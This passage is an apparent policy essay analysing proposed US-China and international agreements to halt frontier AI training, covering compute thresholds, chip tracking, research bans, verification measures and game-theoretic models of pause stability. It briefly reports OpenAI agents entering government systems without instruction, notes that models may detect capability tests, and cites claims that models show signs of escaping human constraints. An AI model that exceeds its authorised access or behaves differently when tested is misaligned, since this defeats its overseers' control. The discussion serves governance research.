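To enforce the limits, the draft would require any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips to be in a declared facility monitored by inspectors. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI describes a cluster of that size as typical of a well-funded university laboratory. Large data centres could stay where they are, under the same owners, but a laboratory with a small cluster might have to move its chips into a larger facility and use them remotely.

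The figure of 16 follows from the limits on training. At 40% of its peak speed, an H100 performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second, and a year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so the largest unmonitored cluster can perform

16 × 4 × 10^14 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 2 × 10^23 FLOP a year.

The hardware would need five years to reach the treaty's limit of 10^24 operations. Scher and colleagues estimate two years because they assume that the owner trains in 8-bit arithmetic at 50% of the hardware's peak rate.

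| Limit | Time on 16 H100s at 40% of the 16-bit rate | Time on the draft's assumptions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring begins | 18 days | 7 days |
| 10^23 FLOP, ban on post-training | 6 months | 73 days |
| 10^24 FLOP, ban on all training | 5 years | 2 years |

The cluster-size threshold therefore protects the main ban fairly well but the post-training ban poorly. Someone with 16 chips and a downloaded model could break the post-training ban within months without owning enough hardware to attract an inspector. Lowering the threshold to eight chips, as in Scher's earlier version, would double the time needed to break either ban but would also bring many more owners under monitoring.

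Someone could also cheat by combining about 18 clusters, each small enough to escape monitoring, to reach 10^24 FLOP in 100 days. The draft treats chips that work together as one cluster, wherever they are, so this would be illegal, but an inspector might not notice that the clusters were connected. Training efficiently over slow links between distant sites is currently hard, and the draft would forbid research on making it easier.

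Finding all the clusters the treaty covers would be difficult. The main text gives each country 120 days to find its covered clusters, register them and move them into declared facilities. An appendix sets out a slower schedule, in which authorities start monitoring sites above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, sites above 1,000 by day 10 and sites above 100 by day 100. Finding the rest takes until the second year, and authorities would do it mostly through compulsory reporting, payments to owners who hand over their chips, sting operations and monitoring of the black market. MIRI concedes that clusters of 16 H100s probably can't be monitored reliably. It accepts this because most of the world's AI chips are in large data centres and 16 chips would take so long to do anything forbidden.

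### New chips

The technical body would also track new chips from the factory to a declared data centre, and any factory it could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members could buy chips from one another fairly freely, but each sale of chipmaking equipment would need the approval of both the United States and China. This stricter rule is meant to prevent a country from joining, building its own chip industry and then leaving. The council could also cap the number of AI chips made each year, so that nobody could stockpile enough to quickly start a banned training run.

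Most of these chips come from Taiwan. China claims Taiwan as its own territory and would not want it to sign a treaty as a state. The paper points out that Taiwan is not a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, yet it admits IAEA inspectors under a three-way arrangement with the agency and the United States. A similar arrangement might work for chip factories.

In data centres, inspectors could use the monitoring tools that researchers are now developing. If the inspectors could not confirm that a site was following the rules, its operator would have to switch the chips off. Owners would therefore bear the cost of immature technology, which could be very large if the agreement began before the tools were ready. Military and intelligence agencies could negotiate less intrusive checks. This makes it easier for governments to sign, but it means inspectors would know least about the sites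 best suited to a secret project.

### Why the draft restricts research

A fixed limit on computation becomes less effective as training methods improve. If methods improve threefold a year, then in two years an unmonitored cluster of 16 chips will be able to do in a year what takes 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP today, which is above the treaty's limit. If they improve sixfold a year, the figure is 7 × 10^24 FLOP. To keep up, governments would have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters, and eventually people's home computers, which the authors would find morally objectionable even if it were possible.

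They also worry that a single invention could make the limits useless with little warning. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for a given result about sevenfold, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress.

The draft therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, and research on training models across scattered sites. It also covers work on designing faster or more efficient AI chips and on better ways to make them. The technical body would decide which of this work to ban and which to allow under supervision. Nobody could fund, publish or teach banned research. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain unrestricted.

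Runs in the monitored band could use only methods on an approved list. This rule would reduce the reward for secret research, because a group that discovered a better training method on hidden chips could not use it on the large clusters without showing the code to inspectors.

The harm to science could still be serious. The same improvement in training might help both a chatbot and a model of proteins, and officials would have to guess where a line of work would lead. The authors agree that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they see no other way to make the limits last. They hope to keep the restrictions narrow outside AI but accept that the restrictions might be broad within it.

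Safety research could suffer too, since some of it involves training better models or studying more capable ones. Under the proposal, existing models would stay available and the technical body could make exceptions. The proposal avoids relying on more capable AI to solve the safety problem, because that AI might itself be untrustworthy. Access to existing models is a stronger answer in 2026 than it would have been in 2023, when, as Amodei argued, models were too weak to teach researchers much. But it is unclear how much slower safety research would go without better models, and slower research would mean a longer halt.

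### Checking on researchers

In his 2025 talk, Scher called verifying the research ban one of the plan's weak points. His later paper, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), lists 28 measures: eight against secret projects, twelve for organisations that have declared themselves, five for monitored chips, and three to stop dangerous models and methods from spreading. Five of the 28, including speeches by national leaders, don't verify anything in the usual sense but might still make cheating less likely.

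Monitoring chips alone will not expose all forbidden research. Scher cites a study of the new methods used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. It found that researchers had developed about half of those methods with fewer than eight H100s. A laboratory could do that work on a cluster half the size of the largest cluster the draft leaves unmonitored. But ideas that succeed in small experiments often fail in large ones, and testing them properly takes more chips.

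The task is easier because relatively few people are involved. The draft puts the technical staff of the top AI companies at about 5,000, and Scher thinks that perhaps tens of thousands of people worldwide have the relevant skills. Inspectors could interview many of them. Most researchers also want to obey the law and keep their jobs. Scher guesses that a criminal ban would cut frontier research effort to between 1% and 10% of its former level. If it fell to 10% and progress slowed in proportion, the computation needed for a given ability would take nearly 13 years to fall tenfold, instead of about 15 months at the current sixfold rate. Both the guess and the assumption of proportional slowing are very uncertain, but they suggest that even an imperfectly enforced ban could make the limits last much longer.

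The measures differ a good deal in how ready they are:

| Measure | State | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rewards, anonymity and asylum for whistleblowers | Usable now | Somebody has to come forward |
| Interviews and intelligence gathering | Usable now | Research leaves fewer physical traces than a weapons programme |
| Signed statements from several employees that no banned work is under way | Usable now | Ineffective against a competent cheat |
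| Polygraphs | In use at American intelligence agencies | Scientists have not found them reliable for screening |
| AI review of an organisation's code | Existing tools need adapting | Someone might trick the AI reviewer or keep code away from it |
| Checks on training data | More research needed | Forbidden improvements are hard to define and to spot |
| Chips that run only approved models | More research needed | The closest precedent, copy protection for films and music, has a poor record |
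| Tests for unexplained gains in ability | Usable with access to the models | Models may notice the test, and a gain is only a reason to investigate |

Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence services are the most promising ways to detect secret projects. In declared organisations, he prefers automated review of code and of what models are asked to do, with people looking only at what the software flags. He warns that governments could use some measures for political repression or to suppress legitimate research if they adopted them without safeguards. He does not say which measures he would reject, but monitoring software on researchers' devices and workplace bans on personal phones are obvious candidates, since a government could easily use them against its critics.

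Hidden data centres are the hardest problem. They matter more as AI takes over research, because a secret project then needs only chips and a copy of a capable model, rather than experts who might reveal it. The 2025 draft focused on training, on the assumption that the models available that August could not speed up the creation of superintelligence much. That assumption is no longer safe, given METR's guess that AI accounts for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. An agreement written today would probably also need strict controls on inference, at least for models able to do AI research.

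### Cheats, leavers and outsiders

A government accused of breaking the rules would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the council found a violation, it could demand more monitoring, make the country give up chips or call for sanctions. But the council would need consensus, so apparently the United States and China could each veto a finding against themselves.

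The draft would also let a member act without the council if it had credible evidence that anyone, inside or outside the agreement, was breaking the limits to develop superintelligence. The member could sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. It would normally have to try sanctions and the UN Security Council first. It would also have to explain publicly what it was attacking and when it would stop, keep harm to civilians low and leave the territory afterwards. Other members would promise not to retaliate against an attack that met these conditions, and the council would review each attack.

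This is the most alarming part of the draft, because a state that never signed could be bombed for training a model that would have been legal anywhere a year earlier. The council might also judge its own members' attacks leniently. The authors answer that governments which see superintelligence as a mortal threat will consider force whatever a treaty says, so it is better to set conditions in advance. They point to Iran, whose nuclear programme was hit by sanctions, a computer virus and, in June 2025, Israeli and American air strikes.

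Written conditions might well prevent some mistakes. But the Iranian case shows only that powerful states are willing to strike, not that strikes solve the problem. Bombing a nuclear power for a violation would also be far more dangerous. North Korea, another of the paper's examples, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

The treaty would first put a milder pressure on countries that stayed out, by requiring members to get special permission before selling them AI chips or chipmaking equipment. Countries that joined could keep using AI chips under supervision. This would give most governments a strong reason to sign, since very few could make such chips themselves.

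A country leaving the treaty would have to give twelve months' notice and, in that time, hand over or disable its large clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. A government that left to build more powerful AI would probably not comply, so the clause mainly gives the other countries a year's warning and a clear breach to respond to. The paper mentions stronger options that the draft leaves out, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's clusters.

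### Higher limits

Three other proposals, by Al Ramiah and co-authors, by Miotti and co-authors, and by Aguirre, set the threshold for a ban between 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP. The next table uses the rate from the 16-chip calculation to show how large an unmonitored cluster could be and still need five years to break the ban.

| Ban above | Largest cluster that needs five years | H100s needed to break the ban in 100 days | Earliest known model above the limit |
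| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^24 FLOP | 16 H100s | 290 | Older than GPT-4 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 160 | 2,900 | GPT-4 (2023) |
| 10^26 FLOP | 1,600 | 29,000 | Grok-3 (2025) |
| 10^27 FLOP | 16,000 | 290,000 | None by mid-2026 |

A higher limit makes enforcement much easier. With a ban at 10^27, inspectors could ignore every site below 16,000 chips, and satellites can probably find most larger sites. University laboratories could keep their clusters, and far fewer researchers and companies would have a reason to oppose the agreement. MIRI acknowledges that large runs are easier to notice but gives the point little weight.

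However, a high limit may not stop anything dangerous. Even a ban at 10^26 would have allowed some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026. A limit that high would delay dangerous AI only if future gains depended on much larger runs, or if governments lowered it later. A ban at 10^25 is a compromise, but monitors would then have to find sites with a few thousand chips or fewer, which are hard to see from above.

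The proposals also differ in who may exceed the limit and how inspectors would detect violations. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) leaves governments to agree on the limit, and adds emergency plans and negotiations on an agency to enforce it. A related policy paper suggested exempting a multinational consortium. A reader commenting on *International treaty for global compute caps* objected that it doesn't matter who builds such an AI if nobody knows how to build it safely. An exemption would give governments a reason to join, because they would share in the benefits, but they would have to trust the consortium to stop in time. Scher and colleagues would consider a globally monitored project only once conditions were safe enough to lift the restrictions.

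Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* relies more on the hardware, which would report its use of computation directly to an international agency. This would require fewer on-site inspectors, but the chips would have to resist tampering by a hostile government, and Scher and colleagues doubt that current chips are secure enough. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025) combines technical limits on chips, supply-chain tracking and legal powers into what it calls a pause button. A government might accept such a system more readily than a decades-long halt, because it could build the controls first and decide later whether to use them.

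*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) makes a milder proposal still, under which developers above a compute threshold would have to pass audits of their models, security and management, overseen by a network of national AI safety institutes. This would preserve more of AI's benefits, but it assumes that auditors can recognise a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues reject that assumption. If they are right, auditors would approve some models that should never have been trained.

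### Surveillance and political will

An agreement to track chips, read training code and interview scientists would give governments powers they could abuse. Scher and colleagues accept this, but they think that carrying on as now is worse. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed the company, they argue, between one and ten people might end up controlling the most powerful technology in history. This argument persuades only people who expect superintelligence fairly soon, because if it is decades away, they would be accepting surveillance now to prevent a distant danger. Scher and colleagues also note that governments already inspect nuclear plants and keep some research secret, and they suggest limiting each authority's powers and making its work public where possible.

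The economic stakes are another obstacle. In his talk, Scher compared AI with the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, which governments agreed to phase out in 1987. He put that market at around $10 billion, while Nvidia alone was worth about $4 trillion. Comparing annual sales with a company's value exaggerates the gap, but AI investors plainly have far more to lose. The United States would also give up its technological lead, as the authors admit.

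MIRI responds to the objection that no government would sign by arguing that many policies gain political support suddenly, after a crisis or a change in public opinion. It also describes a gradual route. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI to attack each other's power grids and hospitals, and would start tracking their own chips. Next they would set up secure channels between officials and warn each other of large training runs. They would then negotiate verifiable limits on training while jointly testing ways to verify them, and turn the result into a formal agreement that other countries could join. The early steps would be useful even if the later ones never happened.

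A slow approach would leave the draft's training limit too loose, though. The negotiations that led to the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty took nine years, on and off. If an AI agreement took only two, sixfold yearly progress would make a run of 10^24 FLOP equivalent to one of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP with today's methods. The negotiators would then have to either set a much lower limit and look for even smaller clusters, or accept more capable new models than the draft was meant to allow.

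## An agreement between the United States and China

The draft treaty needs the consent of the United States and China, and each has a reason to refuse. A country that slows down alone may lose its lead, and one that does so under an agreement has to worry that the other is secretly carrying on. How long an agreement could last depends largely on how fast a country that cheated could get ahead and how soon the other would notice.

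### The fear of losing the lead

Amodei rejects a halt partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He would accept a slower pace if the United States kept its lead, and in his second essay he wants the country to work with China on safety without relaxing its controls on chip exports. David Sacks is warier of government action. Moriarty (2026), in *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, reports that in June Sacks put the American lead at only six to nine months and warned that overregulation could hand it to China. By September he was telling companies to slow down on their own if they wanted to. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, explains that Sacks would rely on product liability to keep companies careful and opposes a government approval system. President Trump has also resisted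 a slowdown, saying it would help China catch up.

Estimates of how far Chinese AI lags behind American AI range from about three months, for Moonshot's best model in December, to nine months, the top of Sacks's range. The AI Futures Project assumes a lag of four to eight months.

Technology executives have promoted the idea of a race for years. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes an advertisement telling Trump that America must win "the AI war", and quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who cited the danger of Chinese dominance to argue against safety regulation. Hyams (2026), in *The real AI threat isn’t China, it’s accelerationism*, wants the two countries to treat safety as a shared priority instead. The executives' financial interest is a reason to check their argument, but it doesn't make them wrong, and a lead of a few months is short compared with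 the slowdowns many safety researchers want.

Parrack (2026) gives a better reply in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, arguing that the main American advantage is having about nine times as much AI computing power as China. If China put half its computing power into research, the United States could match that with under 6% of its own and use the rest for safety work and customers. But American computing power is divided among competing companies, and Parrack considers the possibility that China pools its own while they do not. He also points out that a lead is worth little if China can steal the models or train its own on their answers. A slower pace would give American companies time to improve their security.

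Parrack suggests that pacing might not slow a developer down overall, since safety failures have already delayed OpenAI by weeks or months through forced pauses and a cancelled release. This is possible, but one company's accidents are weak evidence that a more cautious developer would progress faster.

### How long a leader could stop

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan models a leader and a follower that is six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and diffusion, which means learning from or copying the leader's work. Diffusion closes about 10.6% of the remaining gap each month. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to copy, so it needs 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag.

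If research speeds stay constant, the relationship is

catch-up time ÷ original lag = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u,

where u is the follower's progress from diffusion divided by its progress from its own research. A follower that copies nothing catches up in exactly its original lag. At u = 3.9, it takes twice as long.

Gan took the 12-month figure from the AI Futures Project as an assumption and worked backwards to the amount of diffusion it implies. Diffusion would have to account for 81% of the follower's progress at the start, but nobody has measured the real share.

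A leader can also slow down without stopping. In Gan's example, it stays ahead if it uses at least 0.86% of its computing power for capabilities research, compared with 50% at full speed. At 0.5%, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months. The shared rule that worked best in Gan's model of racing American labs allowed only 0.06%, at which the follower would take the lead after about 13.6 months.

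Some domestic rules backfire if the follower keeps racing. One such rule, similar to the waiting period in Amodei's proposed law, makes researchers use older models. It lowers the danger from the leader's own models but raises the overall probability of catastrophe from 80% to 87%, because it slows the leader mostly in the last stretch, when models are most dangerous, and gives the follower time to develop equally dangerous ones. A steadier limit, which allows 5% of computing power for capabilities research and 25% for safety, lowers the probability to 41%.

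### When both sides would keep a pause

Gan next asks when two governments would voluntarily keep a joint pause. Each values survival at 1 and sole control of the most powerful AI at 4, and expects half of that control if both pause or both race. The probability of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. After costs, the outcomes have these values:

| Outcome | Value to a country |
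| --- | --- |
| It secretly advances and the other never responds | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It pauses while the other advances | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, a country does better by advancing whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 1.0 each, although both would prefer 2.5.

Monitoring helps because a country that discovers a breach can restart its own development, which leaves the cheat with 1.0. The threat is believable, since racing is better than sitting still while the other advances. But the discovery has to come before the cheat has caught up. Call the time available w months, and suppose monitors would detect an ongoing breach m times a month on average. The breach then has a probability of e^(−mw) of going unnoticed for long enough. A country has no reason to cheat if

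e^(−mw) × 2.2 ≤ 1.5.

The 2.2 is how much better a successful breach is than a race, and the 1.5 is how much better a joint pause is than a race. Solving for m gives a minimum of 0.383/w.

Monitoring costs each country 27 × m in the example, and no government will pay more for it than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating. So an agreement requires

27 × 0.383 / w ≤ 1.5,

which means that w must be at least 6.89 months. In words, the monitoring needed to deter a breach must cost no more than either country gains from the agreement.

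The window shrinks during the pause. Gan assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months, since a pause in research does not stop factories from making chips. A follower that starts cheating later therefore has more chips and catches up faster, even though the visible gap between the countries hasn't changed.

| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring | Worth paying? |
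| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | No |

The window falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, monitors could still deter a breach, but the two governments would rather race than pay for the monitoring.

Monitoring can be good enough to deter cheating and still fail to catch most breaches in time. At the start of the pause, the minimum monitoring needed to make cheating not worth the risk would have only a 32% chance of catching a breach in time, so a government that cheated anyway would have a 68% chance of success. Reducing that chance to 10% would require monitoring that costs about 5.2, more than three times what cooperation is worth.

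### What moves the date

| Change to the example | Last month at which the agreement holds |
| --- | --- |
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never begins |
| Restarting development takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The leader expects 60% of control in a race | 2.9 |
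| The follower has equal computing power but is six months behind | Never begins |

The example ends at 31.8 months because by then the planned 36-month pause would finish before a cheat could catch up. Shared safety research makes cooperation safer, so a breach is less tempting and both governments are willing to pay more for monitoring.

A follower with equal computing power relies on its own research, which does not fade as the gap narrows, and catches up in 4.4 months. Halving the cost of monitoring would make an agreement possible, but by Gan's formula it would last only about five months. A larger American lead could make an agreement easier to keep by giving the United States longer to respond. But it could also make one harder to keep if China expected to do badly in a race and saw cheating as its best chance.

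All these dates come from scenario inputs, and Gan says there is no evidence to guide the values of survival and control. The direction of the effects is more informative than the months. Several assumptions matter especially:

- *The lag.* If a pause began with the 93-day gap measured in December, the same share of diffusion would give a catch-up time of about six months. That is already below 6.89, so at Gan's price for monitoring the agreement would never begin.
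- *The follower's computing power.* Gan's follower does as much research of its own as 1.7% of the leader's computing power would allow. Parrack's ratio of nine to one gives China about 11%. Gan's results for followers of roughly that strength put the end of the agreement between months 2.5 and 8.
- *What counts as winning.* Gan treats the leader as having lost once the follower passes it. Yet if the follower cheated from the first day and the leader waited out all 36 months, the leader would still be first to build AI that surpasses human experts. A brief Chinese lead would have to be valuable in itself.
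- *Honest alarms.* Monitors in the example never raise a false alarm, and their cost does not include the secrets a country gives away by admitting them.
- *How dangerous a race is.* The threat to restart works only if racing is better than letting the other side win. With an 80% probability of catastrophe in a race, it isn't at first. The agreement becomes possible only after six months of safety research, and ends at month 10.4.

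Even when all the conditions hold, both countries racing remains an equilibrium, as it does for the two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

Gan also assumes that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other, perhaps by using its AI for defence. Under this assumption, a perfectly kept two-year pause leaves a 7% probability of catastrophe. If the other country instead continues until it finishes too, the probability is 79%, so most of the pause's benefit depends on what happens afterwards.

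### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026, describes a longer agreement. It calls the agreement Plan A because the group recommends it but does not predict it. In the scenario, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, pause frontier development in 2035 at about the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. Without the agreement, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan would also make AI companies more open and spread power across more companies and countries.

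The plan differs from a permanent halt (Plan S). According to *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a*, research on aligning and controlling AI would continue throughout. A common argument against a permanent halt is that it would eventually break down and the race would resume.

Training would take place only in licensed data centres that inspectors could visit. According to *Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten post by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, monitors would account for at least 98.5% of China's chips, using verification technology that is one to two years away. China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so it could have hidden up to 30,000 (1.5%), enough for a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 100 days.

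Plan A's pause lasts 60 months, more than three times as long as the agreement in Gan's main example. But Gan assumes that the cheating country can use its whole research programme, and the agreement's time is limited only because that programme keeps getting more chips. If inspectors followed every new chip to a licensed data centre, a secret project would have only the chips it had hidden at the start. With 1.5% of the country's chips, it would do its own research at about an eighth of the usual speed, since Gan assumes that speed rises with the square root of computing power, though it could still learn from the leader's work.

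A five-year pause is therefore plausible only if chip tracking works. The scenario allows six years to get it working before the pause begins, but by then each country would have many more chips to track. Models would also be far more capable at the start of this pause than at the start of Gan's, which could make a small hidden project more dangerous.

Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that the plan's own authors individually give it a 3 to 15% chance of happening. They also estimate a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. If that risk were the same every year, the chance of failure in any five-year period would be about 28%.

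Friedman objects that the scenario treats a common interest as a bargain both sides would keep, and that a scenario can't test a policy by assuming the political change the policy needs. This is a fair criticism of the story. Gan's condition partly answers it by identifying terms that would make the bargain worth keeping, such as cheap monitoring and a quick restart, but it doesn't explain how two governments that distrust each other would come to sign.

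### What the two governments have agreed

Official contact has so far been much more modest. In November 2024 the two countries agreed on the use of AI in nuclear command and control. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) proposed that agreement as a starting point for talks on other military uses. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the countries would establish a protocol for AI safety. He said the United States could hold such talks because it was in the lead, according to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026).

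Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York the weekend before President Xi Jinping's state visit in September. Bessent proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, *Bessent*, 2026). China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' existing trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

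The state visit ended on 25 September with agreements to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November, and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. The American text uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI", but the difference probably means little, since Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. The leaders also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

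An incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. In 2026 OpenAI's agents got into an Australian Medicare statistics portal and a New South Wales parks app without anyone telling them to. If American agents got into a Chinese ministry's systems the same way, officials there might suspect an attack by the US government, and a quick explanation through the channel could calm them. During a future pause, the channel could also let one side explain a false alarm before the other restarts development. But it wouldn't limit either country's training, and it wouldn't reveal a secret project, because a cheating government won't report itself.

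In a speech on November 10, Bessent said the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before release and how to keep people in control of them, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. By early December, no one seems to have reported that the November round took place.

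Trump supports these talks but opposes a slowdown. He has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, according to Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026), although Bessent says Trump ordered the dialogue. The two positions are compatible because the United States can exchange warnings without losing any of its lead, but it could lose that lead in a joint pause, as Scher and colleagues concede of their treaty.

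### What Chinese officials and analysts say

Xi was more cautious than Trump at the summit, saying that AI must develop under human control. Three days after it ended, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry whether talks between the two countries would be enough to govern AI worldwide. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said China was willing to keep talking to the United States but wanted the United Nations to be the main channel. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) quotes him as calling for a relationship based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". Washington has long disagreed with China's preference for the UN, which also fits poorly with the draft treaty, since the treaty would give both countries a veto and most others little say.

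George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, thinks the decision to continue the dialogue was significant in itself. He told the Associated Press that a mechanism for the two countries to notify each other of AI risks could set a precedent for other countries.

Chinese statements about the dangers of AI became stronger in November. On the 3rd, the country's economic planning agency said it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for AI systems from development to use. The same month, Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay called *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this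 the strongest language on the subject to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

The party uses Qiushi to explain its thinking to its own officials, so the essay is better evidence of concern than a remark meant for foreigners. In Gan's terms, a government that sees a race as more dangerous gains more from a joint pause and will put more resources into monitoring one. The essay also weakens the claim that China would never discuss limits, but it does not commit the government to anything, and safety standards need not slow development.

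### Export controls as leverage

The United States could keep its controls on chip exports, to hold back Chinese developers and gain time to respond to a breach, or it could offer to relax them in return for Chinese restraint. So far it has kept the subject out of the talks. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that the September proposal did not cover export controls.

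Keeping the controls adds fairly little time in Gan's model. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, a rough stand-in for tighter hardware limits, lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 13.3, while halving diffusion lengthens it to 14.9. This suggests that American companies could gain more time by protecting their models and methods than the government could by restricting chips. However, the model assumes that China gets most of its progress from diffusion, which has not been measured. If Chinese developers now rely mainly on their own research, chips matter more.

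Relaxing export controls is the obvious concession for the United States to offer, but it could undermine the agreement. With more chips, China could catch up faster if it cheated, and if the follower has as much computing power as the leader, there is too little time for any agreement at Gan's price for monitoring. The United States could reduce this problem by selling only chips that go to inspected data centres and report their location. China would get computing power for its hospitals, factories and consumer services, and the United States would learn where some of China's chips were. A promise to resume exports in stages, after successful inspections, would also give China a reason to keep complying.

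### States and companies outside the agreement

Gan's model has only two countries, but others could use a pause to catch up. Scher and colleagues expected this to take an outsider perhaps a couple of years, which is longer than the agreement lasts in Gan's main example. For a short pause, then, the greater danger is that the United States or China cheats. A five-year pause would have to include other countries or hold them back.

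A company outside the agreement, in France or the Gulf for example, could download Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and improve it with reinforcement learning. Many governments and some private investors could also afford a new training run of 10^26 FLOP, at about $200 million, if they could get the chips.

The United States and China could make this harder by acting together. They could stop their companies from publishing the weights of the strongest models, which would end the easiest form of diffusion, and refuse to supply chips to countries that allowed large training runs. Outsiders would still have the models and chips they already hold. A country outside the agreement could also host a secret project for one of its members, and Megaspeed in Singapore and the missing servers from Malaysia suggest that chips sent through other countries can disappear.

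The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea make chipmaking machines, chips and memory that almost every large AI project needs, so they could strengthen a pause by joining it or weaken it by selling to others. They are unlikely to give up that business for an agreement they had no part in writing, which is a practical argument for the wider talks China says it wants. But consulting every UN member would take much longer, and developers would keep improving their models in the meantime. The United States and China could instead begin with a short pause of their own and negotiate with these three countries first.
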